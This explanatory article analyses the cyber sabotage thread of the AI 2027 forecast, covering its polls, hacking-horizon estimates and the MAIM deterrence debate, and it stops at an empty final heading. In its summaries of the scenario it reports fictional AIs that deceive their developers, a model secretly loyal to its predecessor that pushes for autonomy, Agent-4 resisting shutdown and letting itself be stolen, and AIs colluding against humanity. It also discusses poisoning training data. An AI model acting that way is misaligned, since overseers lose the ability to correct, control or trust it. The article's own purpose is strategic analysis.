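# Retaliatory cyber sabotage between rival AI projects in the AI 2027 scenario

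## What happens in the story: the theft, the retaliation and what follows

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it in April 2025. The story follows one American and one Chinese AI project month by month, from the unreliable assistants of 2025 to machines that outdo the best humans at every mental task, and has two alternative endings. The sabotage begins in February 2027, when China steals the leading American AI and the US President responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese project.

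Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander turned their material into a readable narrative. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that Kokotajlo had promised a sequel to his earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like," and later founded the AI Futures Project to produce it. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

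The web edition of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* carries a notice that the scenario is not a recommendation and that its goal is "predictive accuracy". A later note adds that the authors do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. The President's order to launch cyberattacks in the story is therefore a prediction of what a president plausibly would do, and the authors leave open whether one should. They published their recommendations in July 2026 in a separate work, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

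The title also misleads some readers about the date. A November 2025 note explained that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area, while their medians were somewhat later. Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again and estimated that real progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. A reader commenting on that update on the project's blog cited November 2028 as Kokotajlo's new median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, and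 2028 as the new most likely year.

The theft and everything after it fall in the less certain part of the forecast. AI 2027 describes its predictions up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones, because after that AI starts to speed up AI research and trend lines are no longer a safe guide. It says events in 2027 could run up to five times slower or faster than depicted.

### The two projects and what they fight over

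The American project is OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever real one is ahead. DeepCent stands in for the leading Chinese company. OpenBrain uses its AIs, which it calls Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, mainly to speed up its own research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a project's algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, one week of work yields what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier covers only better methods, which AI 2027 assumes account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, or compute. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, and Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027.

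A rival that copied OpenBrain's model weights, the learned numbers that make up its trained AI, could run the AI and get the same help. The weights are a single file of several terabytes, stored on a well-guarded server.

China has good reason to want OpenBrain's model weights. In mid-2026 it has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, much of it older and harder to work with, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary therefore nationalises AI research, pools the companies' work under DeepCent's lead and creates the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The CDZ is a guarded site with a huge datacenter and secure housing and offices for researchers, and it receives more than 80% of China's new AI chips.

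Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights but expects that it may succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore debate whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model. AI 2027 does not describe them considering American retaliation.

### February 2027: the theft and the answer to it

OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. The officials are most interested in its hacking ability. A single copy of Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, and they find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The Defense Department considers this a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone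 suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President listens to tech industry advisers who oppose the idea and only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract.

The new rules come too late to prevent the theft. Spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years have also alerted China's leaders to Agent-2's importance, and the leaders order the model stolen. In AI 2027, the operation takes less than two hours. Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable, so the President has none of the usual difficulty in identifying who was responsible.

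The first response is defensive. Military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team, and the company shuts most of its datacenters' external connections. It keeps the fast links between the datacenters that train its models, because throttling them would slow progress too much, but adds monitoring and encryption to those links.

Then the President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. Sabotage here means slowing or damaging a rival's project rather than stealing from it. The Chinese theft leaves OpenBrain with a working Agent-2, though no longer as its sole possessor. The retaliation gets only four sentences despite its consequences. AI 2027 names no targets or methods, and does not mention whether copies of Agent-2, whose hacking had so impressed the officials, take part. The operations "fail to do serious, immediate damage". Both sides move military assets around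 Taiwan to show that they are serious, and DeepCent rushes to get its stolen model running.

### Why the attacks do so little

AI 2027 attributes the retaliation's limited effect to the CDZ, which by February 2027 holds 40% of China's AI compute, equivalent to about 2 million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2024) and drawing 2 gigawatts. China has put the site behind an air gap, meaning that its network has no connection to any outside network, and has split it internally into separate compartments. Copies of an AI that search the internet for weaknesses have no direct way in, however many there are. China began building the CDZ in mid-2026, more than half a year before the theft, so its defences are already in place when the retaliation comes.

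Much of the other 60% runs ordinary services across the Chinese economy, such as recommendation algorithms for social networks, and attacking it would hardly affect AI research. But a chart beside the chapter also shows DeepCent compute outside the CDZ, and AI 2027 does not explain why American hackers fail to do serious damage to that. The August chapter gives a partial answer. By then the CDZ has 60% of national compute, about 5 million H100-equivalents and 4 gigawatts. DeepCent uses another 15% at other sites for lower-stakes work, and China keeps chips at poorly secured sites out of the joint effort because it fears American cyberattacks. (In the main text, "almost all" of China's compute is working for DeepCent, but these figures, which come from a footnote, add up to 75%.) The threat of sabotage therefore keeps China from fully using some of its chips, even where no attack succeeds.

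In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and counted the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss. The group, which says it has no expertise on China, thought it would probably have heard if Beijing had merged its AI projects and put compute first. Its guess of a 12% compute share still looked reasonable to it. If China never gathers its chips in one fortified place, the story's explanation for why the first cyberattacks fail no longer holds, and American hackers would face more scattered targets.

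In the story, China benefits quickly from the theft. Its mix of chips is difficult to run together efficiently, but solving this mostly takes effort and testing, and the stolen Agent-2 is well suited to both. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its hardware almost as well as the Americans use theirs. It still falls behind afterwards, which AI 2027 attributes mainly to its shortage of compute.

### From cyberattacks to plans for air strikes

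By August 2027 OpenBrain's multiplier has reached 25 and DeepCent's 10, which puts DeepCent about two months behind. The White House now takes seriously the idea that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack. It tightens chip export controls, and wiretaps on OpenBrain employees expose the last Chinese spy. It also makes plans in case America's lead is threatened. One is to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President powers over private industry, to seize the datacenters of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. Officials also ask the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese datacenters, such as with missiles or bombs, as a last resort.

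Beijing is also making plans, more urgently because it is losing. The doves there suggest trying again to steal the weights, perhaps by physically infiltrating a datacenter. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of America's AI chips. China would also gain from an arms control treaty and approaches American diplomats about one, without success. Washington has discussed treaties too, but prefers to widen its lead.

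Sabotage, which was a punishment for theft in February, comes up again in October as a way to gain time for safety work. OpenBrain's safety researchers have found signs that Agent-4, the newest model, is working against the company, and a whistleblower has leaked their memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company's leadership, and the worried researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4. Their less worried colleagues and some executives object that a slowdown would give up the lead over DeepCent unless the government either sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably take kinetic strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely, so the apparent difficulty of sabotage becomes an argument for continuing the race.

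### The two endings

The story splits at the committee's vote. In the race ending, the members decide by 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and hides this from the humans. In November 2027 Agent-5 argues for more autonomy, promising better power plants, profitable products, "untraceable cyberattacks on China" and a decisive victory in the arms race. The committee is delighted and grants much of what Agent-5 seeks. AI 2027 never shows such an attack, and in this branch the offer serves mainly to help Agent-5 gain autonomy. China, now three months behind and also frightened of its own AI, proposes unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The President refuses because America is winning. Over the next two years both countries arm at the urging of their AIs. The AIs then arrange a sham peace, and in 2030 an AI they designed together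 kills nearly everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6 to 4 for slowing down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a weaker but more transparent model. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 it and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability. The US government has merged the trailing American companies' compute into OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. DeepCent works entirely inside China's Centralized Development Zone, and both sides have security strong enough to resist a hostile state. AI 2027 calls the result a cyberwarfare deadlock.

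In a footnote, AI 2027 describes steady mutual sabotage that partly succeeds. American attacks, and the threat of them, slow DeepCent by about 25%. Part of the slowdown comes from having to test each dataset many times in case someone has poisoned it, meaning tampered with the data to spoil the AI that learns from it. OpenBrain is slowed less because it has more compute. DeepCent's concentration in one place also gives it a single point of failure, and so more reason for internal checks.

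With a 25% slowdown, a rival two months behind would need about two months and three weeks to cover the same ground. This modest gain may explain why the executives in October thought that sabotage strong enough to protect a real pause would require bombing.

Tensions remain high during the deadlock. China fears that America's compute will soon give the US an unbeatable lead. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. A footnote here links to the paper that proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Diplomats consider several possible agreements but reach none.

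By February 2028 the US has gained the advantage. OpenBrain's Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent-1, and the US can use hundreds of thousands of AI agents to plan and carry out disruption of the CDZ. The agents work around the site's air gap. According to AI 2027, the most promising routes into such a secure site are through what it needs from outside: the supply chain for new chips, the few people involved, and power and other resources. American sabotage now slows China by 40%, so six weeks' progress takes ten weeks. According to a footnote, this figure includes both the direct effect of attacks and the time China gives up to defend itself. AI 2027 does not separate the two.

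It is also unclear how the 40% reduction fits with DeepCent's multiplier of 150. If 150 already includes the effect of sabotage, DeepCent would be at 250 without it and ahead of OpenBrain, whose lead AI 2027 attributes to compute. If the 40% still has to be subtracted, DeepCent is at 90, which is hard to describe as "close behind". The story supports either reading, but they differ greatly in how much sabotage matters.

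China stays in the race. Safer-3 gives the President three options, and he rejects a compromise and chooses to pursue outright victory, although China is already hinting at war. By June 2028 DeepCent has a superhuman model, DeepCent-2, and the people in charge of it trust it. In July it secretly offers the American AI, now Safer-4, a deal to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space.

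## The authors' case: expert polls, hacking forecasts and estimated slowdowns

The story's figures for hacking and sabotage are based on *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a background paper published with it in April 2025. Dean estimated how well the two projects guard their work, how well their AIs can hack and how much each side slows the other, at intervals from December 2024 to December 2027. The estimates follow the race ending, in which OpenBrain never pauses. They draw on a hacking benchmark, two small polls from AI security workshops and reasoning about incentives.

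The authors expect AI to become good at hacking early. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander expects people to be frightened by AI hacking before AI bioterrorism, because AI was already improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and the world has more hackers than would-be terrorists.

### Security levels and the expected course of sabotage

The forecast takes its security scale from RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights. Each of the five levels is defined by the strongest kind of attacker a system can withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend, and Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders with up to $1 million. Level 5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which may spend $1 billion and employ about 1,000 people over several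 years.

Under Dean's more exact definition, a project reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of defeating the corresponding attacker's attempt to steal its weights within two months. OpenBrain and DeepCent are both at level 3 in December 2026. DeepCent reaches level 4 by April 2027, ahead of OpenBrain, and both reach level 5 in December 2027.

These levels measure protection against theft rather than sabotage. A thief has to get terabytes of data out of a building, whereas a saboteur only has to get something small in or cut off the power. RAND left the poisoning of training data out of its list of attacks and also set aside the protection of a model's integrity and availability, which a saboteur would target. The forecast has no separate scale for sabotage, so DeepCent's lead in security is only indirect evidence that it could withstand the American retaliation.

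The timetable is also fast. RAND thought that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and deploy. Dean allows about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5, assuming the government makes it a top priority and AIs that are superhuman at security help. If that is too optimistic, both projects stay exposed for longer, and sabotage on both sides should work better than forecast.

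China hardens its project first because it fears sabotage more than theft. In mid-2026 it is too far behind to have many secrets the Americans would want, but its leaders worry that the US will use cyberattacks to win the race.

The attacks start in 2026 with minor data poisoning. After the theft of Agent-2, both sides step them up. At first they keep the attacks secret, because an undetected bug can hamper a project for weeks or months. Later, when relations are already bad, they care less about being noticed. Meanwhile, each side's AI agents keep finding and patching security holes.

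Secret sabotage is an awkward form of retaliation, because China's leaders do not learn that they have been punished if DeepCent never discovers the bug. But the story only rules out "serious, immediate damage" in February, so there could still be hidden bugs that do harm slowly.

Dean tentatively expects that in 2028 both sides will approach a limit at which defence has the advantage. In a footnote to the December 2027 chapter of the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an older theory paper for much the same view. Yet by February 2028 in that ending, the balance is tipping towards the American attackers. Both can be true if the limit is still some way off, but the authors give no date for it.

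### What the polls asked

The first poll took place on 16 November 2024 at a workshop in Berkeley run by FAR.Labs. Of about 30 participants, 27 answered. Twenty-one agreed that a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights" from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that no AI company would reach level 5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the government helped. Fifteen disagreed that a government with a budget of over $100 billion could get a whole AI project to level 5 in under six months.

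The second poll, held over Zoom on 23 January 2025, asked about sabotage. Dean gives its size as ten people and its response rate as 90%, so perhaps only nine answered. Participants were told to assume that the US and China were in a cyberwar against each other's AI development and that China's AI had a hacking horizon of one day, meaning it could do half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person team a day. They estimated how many days the American AI's horizon would have to be for the US to gain "at least an extra 1 month lead within 3 months" through sabotage.

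The answer was 23.2 days, or about 23 times China's horizon. The forecast widens this to a range of roughly 10 to 50 times. It counts a gain of one month in every three as a slowdown of about 33%, since China would do two months' work in three months.

It is hard to know how much to rely on the 23.2 figure, because the table of results does not indicate whether it is a mean or a median. With so few participants and no upper limit on the answer, the two could differ greatly. For example, nine answers of 10 and one of 142 would give a mean of 23.2 but a median of 10. Participants also had no cases to check their guesses against, because nobody has watched two states fight a cyberwar with AIs of known ability.

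The first poll is somewhat more reliable because it was larger and its question was simpler. Even if the 27 respondents had been a random sample of security experts, the true share in agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. But they were attending a workshop on AI security, so they had probably thought about the subject more than most, and were probably also more worried about it. The data are unpublished and the answers anonymous, so outsiders cannot check who took part. The poll does show that, in late 2024, most of this small, interested group expected a theft.

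Some of the other answers fit the story less well. The January group gave a 46.9% chance that, if a state stole frontier weights in 2027, the US government would find out in under a month. The government can't retaliate for a theft it doesn't know about. Dean adjusted the figure "up slightly" because the government is paying closer attention in the story, and then assumed that it does find out. The group also gave a 32.8% chance that the government would respond to such a theft by urgently raising security to level 5 within six months. It gave a 41.5% chance that a datacenter the size of Stargate, OpenAI's planned giant cluster, would reach level 5 before 2028. The forecast allows 12 months instead of six and has the leading American project reach level 5 just in time.

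A story has to pick one course of events, and it can reasonably include some events that are slightly less likely than not. But a sequence of several such events is much less likely than any one of them. The polls support the theft better than the prompt discovery and response that follow it.

### From hacking ability to lost progress

To estimate the hacking horizons, Dean started from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from four professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and 25 hours per problem. An AI that could solve all 40 would have a hacking horizon of about five hours. The forecast divides the 25 hours by five because competition problems are clearly specified and always have a solution, while real hackers may have to try several approaches before one works.

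OpenBrain's AI reaches that point in December 2026. After that, the benchmark is no longer useful, and the forecast assumes that hacking ability grows along with the progress multiplier. The hacking horizons for 2027 are therefore not independent evidence, and they would be lower if AI sped up research less than in the story.

The table gives the two horizons and the slowdown rates, which are the estimated reductions in each project's progress multiplier from the other side's sabotage. The American advantage column is the first horizon divided by the second.

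| Date | OpenBrain's horizon | DeepCent's horizon | US advantage | DeepCent slowed by | OpenBrain slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.7 times | under 1% | under 1% |
| Dec 2025 | 50 minutes | 12 minutes | 4.2 times | under 1% | under 1% |
| Dec 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2.5 times | 2% | 1% |
| Apr 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 2.4 times | 3% | 2% |
| Aug 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 4 times | 10% | 3% |
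| Dec 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 50 times | 40% | 5% |

By these numbers, the retaliation of February 2027 should achieve very little. The US advantage is about 2.5 times, while the poll put the advantage needed for a substantial effect at 23 times. A slowdown of 2% or 3% sets DeepCent back less than a day per month. The poll's starting point, a horizon of one day, is also close to DeepCent's ten hours in April, just after the retaliation, because Dean seems to count about eight working hours to a day. To gain the extra month, the US would then need a horizon of around 200 hours, and it has 24.

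Besides the air gap, the forecast thus gives a second reason for the failure, which is that Agent-2 is not far enough ahead of what China has. If the air gap is what matters, American attacks on Chinese sites without one should have worked in February, but if the problem is the small lead in hacking, those attacks would also have disappointed.

Nearly all of the change comes in the last four months of 2027. OpenBrain's horizon grows 500-fold between August and December, to about a century of full-time work by the five-person team, while DeepCent's grows 40-fold. If the advantage rises smoothly from 4 to 50, it passes the poll's threshold around November. The 40% slowdown therefore depends on the fastest and most speculative part of the forecast.

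In the race ending, DeepCent's progress multiplier in December 2027 is 200, after a 40% slowdown. If the slowdown applies to the whole multiplier, it would have been 200 divided by 0.6, or about 333, without sabotage. But the slowdown rate is loosely defined as the part of the multiplier that the other side can "counterfactually prevent from increasing from one period to the next", which could mean that the 40% applies only to the growth since August. The multiplier was 10 then, so it has grown by 190. Dividing 190 by 0.6 gives growth of about 317 without sabotage and a multiplier of about 327, so the two readings give similar results for December.

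A footnote supports the first reading but conflicts with the table. Dean writes there that in August 2027 China slowed OpenBrain's multiplier to 25, when it would otherwise have been 27.78. Dividing 25 by 0.9 gives 27.78, so the example applies a 10% slowdown to the whole multiplier. But the table has China slowing OpenBrain by only 3% in August, which would mean a multiplier of about 25.8 without sabotage. The 10% figure is for how much OpenBrain slowed China, so the footnote most likely took its number from the wrong row. The discrepancy does not affect the rest of the forecast, and the table fits better with the text, which has China's hacking lagging well behind.

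In the race ending, sabotage widens a lead that OpenBrain would have had anyway. In December, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1,000, five times DeepCent's. If neither side had sabotaged the other, the multipliers would be about 1,050 and 333, and OpenBrain would still be more than three times as fast.

### Does the 40% fit the slowdown ending?

The slowdown ending has the same 40%, in February 2028, but OpenBrain's multiplier of 200 is then only a third higher than DeepCent's 150. In the race ending, OpenBrain's multiplier was five times as high as DeepCent's.

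The forecast gives no hacking horizons for this ending, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. In August 2027, a 2.5-times lead in the multiplier corresponds to a 4-times lead in hacking, and in December a 5-times lead corresponds to a 50-times lead. Extending either relationship down to a multiplier one third higher suggests a hacking lead of between 1.5 and 2 times. That is smaller than the lead the US had in December 2026, when its sabotage slowed DeepCent by 2%. The estimate for two months earlier in this ending is even stranger, because China is already slowed by 25% when the two sides' AIs are about equally able.

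Greater compute could explain part of this. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute, compared with twice as much in the race ending, so it can run many more hacking agents. The hacking horizon measures how hard a task an AI can manage, not how many copies work at once. Extra agents would help more against the suppliers and staff outside a sealed site than against the site itself, which has few openings.

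Defensive precautions may explain more. The slowdown ending's 25% and 40% include the slowdown from China's own precautions, but it is unclear whether the figures in the forecast's table do. That slowdown depends on how much China fears an attack, and China could fear one a great deal even from an equally able opponent. A 25% loss at equal ability is then believable, although most of it would come from precautions and only a little from successful attacks.

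The rise from 25% to 40% is harder to explain. DeepCent's security was already extreme in December, and OpenBrain's compute advantage came from a merger that was complete by then. Between December and February, OpenBrain gains a small lead and both AIs become more capable. The increase in capability may matter more than the lead. In the forecast's table, the US advantage is about 4 times in both December 2025 and August 2027, yet the slowdown rises from under 1% to 10%. The US was hardly trying in 2025, which explains some of the difference, but AIs that can do months of expert work may also find weaknesses that less capable ones cannot, whatever resources the defender has.

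The 40% is possible in the slowdown ending, but it isn't supported by Dean's model, which was built for a race in which the US pulls far ahead. The same figure appears in both endings, and the authors may have carried it over.

### Tabletop exercises and later work

Kokotajlo and colleagues also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, companies and AIs, and collected feedback from over 100 people. They say the exercises forced them to be concrete and gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape. They do not report how often players chose sabotage, or how the person running the game decided whether it worked. The exercises may show that people playing a president find it natural to order retaliation, but they cannot show how much damage the attacks would do, because the organisers' own assumptions determine that.

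Readers objected that the story underestimated China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* responds that the US has the advantage in compute. It estimates that the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. Even if China gathers most of its share into one project while US compute stays split up, the leading American company has 15 to 20% of world compute and the Chinese project has 10%. Theft helps China but never fully closes its gap of three to six months with the US.

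The essay does not mention sabotage as a reason for America's lead. This agrees with the December calculation, in which OpenBrain stays well ahead without sabotage. For people who want the US to win, the essay recommends enforcing export controls on chips, which would cost a few hundred million dollars. It also warns against excessive security, because many researchers will quit if a project moves them to a military base and takes away their phones. An attacker could therefore slow a rival just by frightening it into such measures. Much of the 25% in the slowdown ending seems to come about this way.

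AI Futures Project's sequel scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), does not mention cyberattacks on DeepCent. It supposes that OpenBrain has two close American competitors and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. China steals Agent-2 much as before, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the companies' security teams and tightens their contracts. The sequel covers those four months in a few paragraphs, so it may have left out the attacks for brevity, but its later events do not depend on them.

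In October, Agent-4, which helps run OpenBrain's security, deliberately lets Chinese hackers take a copy of itself. Nobody at OpenBrain notices, so the President does not respond. Respondents to the January poll gave slightly better than even odds to a theft that the government does not discover within a month, though in this case an AI on the inside causes it.

Sabotage does come up in November. By then Agent-4 has spread its weights around the world, and several countries use it for cyberattacks to slow American AI progress. The US retaliates with its own cyberattacks, but these again do little, because its AI, Elara-3, is a weaker hacker than Agent-4, and Agent-4 helps the countries recover quickly. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's datacenter in the United Arab Emirates. The US destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further.

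Daniel Kokotajlo says that so much upheaval within a few months, followed by a grand treaty, feels a bit too fast and too optimistic to him. He takes it seriously anyway, because similar things happen "quite often" in the group's tabletop exercises.

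## The strategic argument: does sabotage deter, delay or provoke a rival?

A cyberattack on DeepCent after the theft of Agent-2 could aim to punish China, deter it from stealing again, deny it the use of the stolen AI or help America win the race. AI 2027 presents the attacks simply as retaliation and leaves open which of these aims the President has. An attack that achieves one aim can make another harder to achieve.

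### What the retaliation could achieve

Punishment is the easiest of these aims to achieve, since the attack only has to do harm that China notices. The February attacks do little damage, so they barely achieve even that. They may still let the President show voters and allies that he responded, although moving military forces around Taiwan does that more visibly than a hidden bug in DeepCent's code.

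Deterrence depends on what China expects to happen if it steals again. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines deterrence as penalizing an action to make it less attractive. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adversaries must also believe that the United States will follow through on its commitments. The February attacks would strengthen that belief because they show that the President is willing to act, but they also show how little harm he can do. China has gained an AI that doubled OpenBrain's progress multiplier, and in the forecast American sabotage then lowers DeepCent's own multiplier by only 2 or 3%, so China should want to steal again.

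In AI 2027, China doesn't steal Agent-3, more because the theft would be difficult and bring little benefit than because China fears retaliation. According to a footnote, Agent-3 is roughly 10 terabytes and OpenBrain has closed many of its datacenters' fast connections, so getting the file out would take more than three months. American intelligence agencies are also confident they would notice China preparing to do this. DeepCent is only two or three months behind for most of 2027, so by the time a stolen model arrived, China might have one nearly as good. This is deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed or not worth the trouble.

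Whether China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 seemed a toss-up when AI 2027 was written. Repeated theft now looks somewhat more likely, because developers have moved towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and limits on uploads protect smaller files less. China could also train its own model on an American model's answers (distillation), which doesn't require the weights. That only works if Chinese engineers can query the American model, and OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for much of the story. Still, if China can keep copying American models, a single round of weak retaliation will not stop it.

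Denying China the use of Agent-2 is much harder than punishing China for stealing it. The weights are several terabytes, which fit on a few hard drives, so China can keep spare copies offline where no hacker can delete them. American hackers could only attack what DeepCent needs to run the model, mainly chips and power, and most of the chips that matter are behind the CDZ's air gap.

The US could instead attack China's trust in the stolen model. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might plant hidden malicious code in American AIs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the US might then be afraid to use them for sensitive military work. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The US could make the same false claim about Agent-2. DeepCent would have to spend time checking the model, but the bluff would stop working once the checks found nothing.

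Winning the race requires slowing DeepCent by more than China slows OpenBrain. AI 2027 assumes, with considerable uncertainty, that the two sides' sabotage roughly cancels out. This fits its slowdown rates for early 2027 but not for December, when sabotage slows DeepCent by 40% and OpenBrain by 5%. The assumption may have been meant only for the months when the race is close, or it may not have been fully worked into the numbers. AI 2027 also regards sabotage as a somewhat under-explored part of its story. If attackers have a larger advantage than it assumes, both projects could slow down a lot, and events would look more like the standoff that MAIM's proponents describe.

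Sabotage can also help a rival by pushing it to centralise its AI projects. China builds the CDZ partly because it fears American sabotage, and any attack confirms that fear. Strict security slows DeepCent's researchers, but centralisation also gives them chips and colleagues from other companies. The net effect depends on how scattered the rival's resources were beforehand. An ineffective cyberattack on a country whose best chips are spread across many competing companies could do more to unite its AI effort than to slow it.

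### MAIM: sabotage as a threat made in advance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published a month before AI 2027. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction during the Cold War, when neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

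The argument is that rivals have strong reasons to sabotage a superintelligence project before it is finished. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could develop weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps including a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals could not rely on the state's promises of good behaviour, because it would be powerful enough to break them without consequences.

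Rivals would also have the means to stop the leading state's bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that frontier datacenters are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that most AI companies have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. If the leading state knows this, it should expect its bid to fail and decide not to make one, in which case nobody has to carry out the threat.

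MAIM's escalation ladder begins with espionage to find out what a rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil training data or degrade a training run. Overt cyberattacks follow, for example on a datacenter's cooling or power supply, and then possibly kinetic strikes. Each step is supposed to warn the rival that worse will follow. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to discuss their red lines, let rivals verify what they are doing, and put datacenters far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They advise states against hardening their projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a breakout.

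The retaliation in AI 2027 differs from MAIM in three ways. Under MAIM, the threat comes before the rival acts, so the rival can avoid an attack by holding back. By the time the President acts in February, China already has Agent-2, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the theft. He also made no specific threat beforehand that could have changed the decision to steal. Finally, MAIM is mainly a way for a state that is behind to restrain the leader, but here the leader is attacking DeepCent, which is behind and catching up.

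China's theft resembles MAIM more than the US retaliation does. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a reader wrote that stealing weights is arguably a "maiming attack", the proponents' term for an attack on a rival's AI project, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. On that reading, China takes the kind of step MAIM predicts from a worried rival, and the US retaliates and keeps racing. MAIM's critics warn of this outcome, though one theft in a fictional scenario is weak evidence for their view.

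### Would sabotage delay a project for long?

The basic practical objection to sabotage is that cyberattacks rarely disable anything reliably, or for more than days or weeks. A large country has dozens of major datacenter sites run by several operators. Each attack also reveals the weakness it used, which defenders can then repair. AI may improve hacking, but it will also help defenders make those repairs.

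This objection is strong against overt attacks that shut machines down and weaker against hidden ones. If developers discover only at the end that someone has spoiled a training run, they may lose months of work even though the machines never stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might avoid the riskiest methods to make an attack less likely. Both effects are plausible, but they would only slow the race, which falls short of the original paper's claim that no power would dare to attempt a grab for dominance.

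The effects of physical attacks last longer, though probably not as long as one might expect. In AI 2027, the CDZ's size and its share of the national total imply that China's AI compute grows from the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips in February 2027 to about 8.3 million in August, or 2.8-fold per year. At that rate, destroying 90% of that compute would set China's stock of chips back by a little over two years.

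Destroying only the CDZ in August would leave 40% of the national compute total. DeepCent used 75% of the total before the strike, so if the government gave it everything left, it would still have slightly more than half of its former compute. This calculation excludes the loss of researchers and power supplies, which could matter a great deal, and any damage to chip factories.

Hitting chip factories would delay a country for longer, because most of the chips it will use in a few years do not exist yet. But this works best early, before there is clear evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify bombing anyone. Later, many of the chips a project needs are already installed. An attacker could keep destroying new datacenters as they open, but that would amount to a continuing war. Extensive strikes on compute would delay a project by an estimated one to five years, and probably by no more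 than three if it is already within a year of superintelligence. A blockade or a limited strike could backfire by prompting the target's government to hand the surviving chips to its leading company.

A delay of that length would be enormous in AI 2027, where DeepCent is about two months behind in August. But it would not settle the matter permanently, and the two countries would have to decide how to use the time while one of them rebuilt after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a temporary arrangement and hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a system of verification.

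### Can a rival see what is going on, and where is the line?

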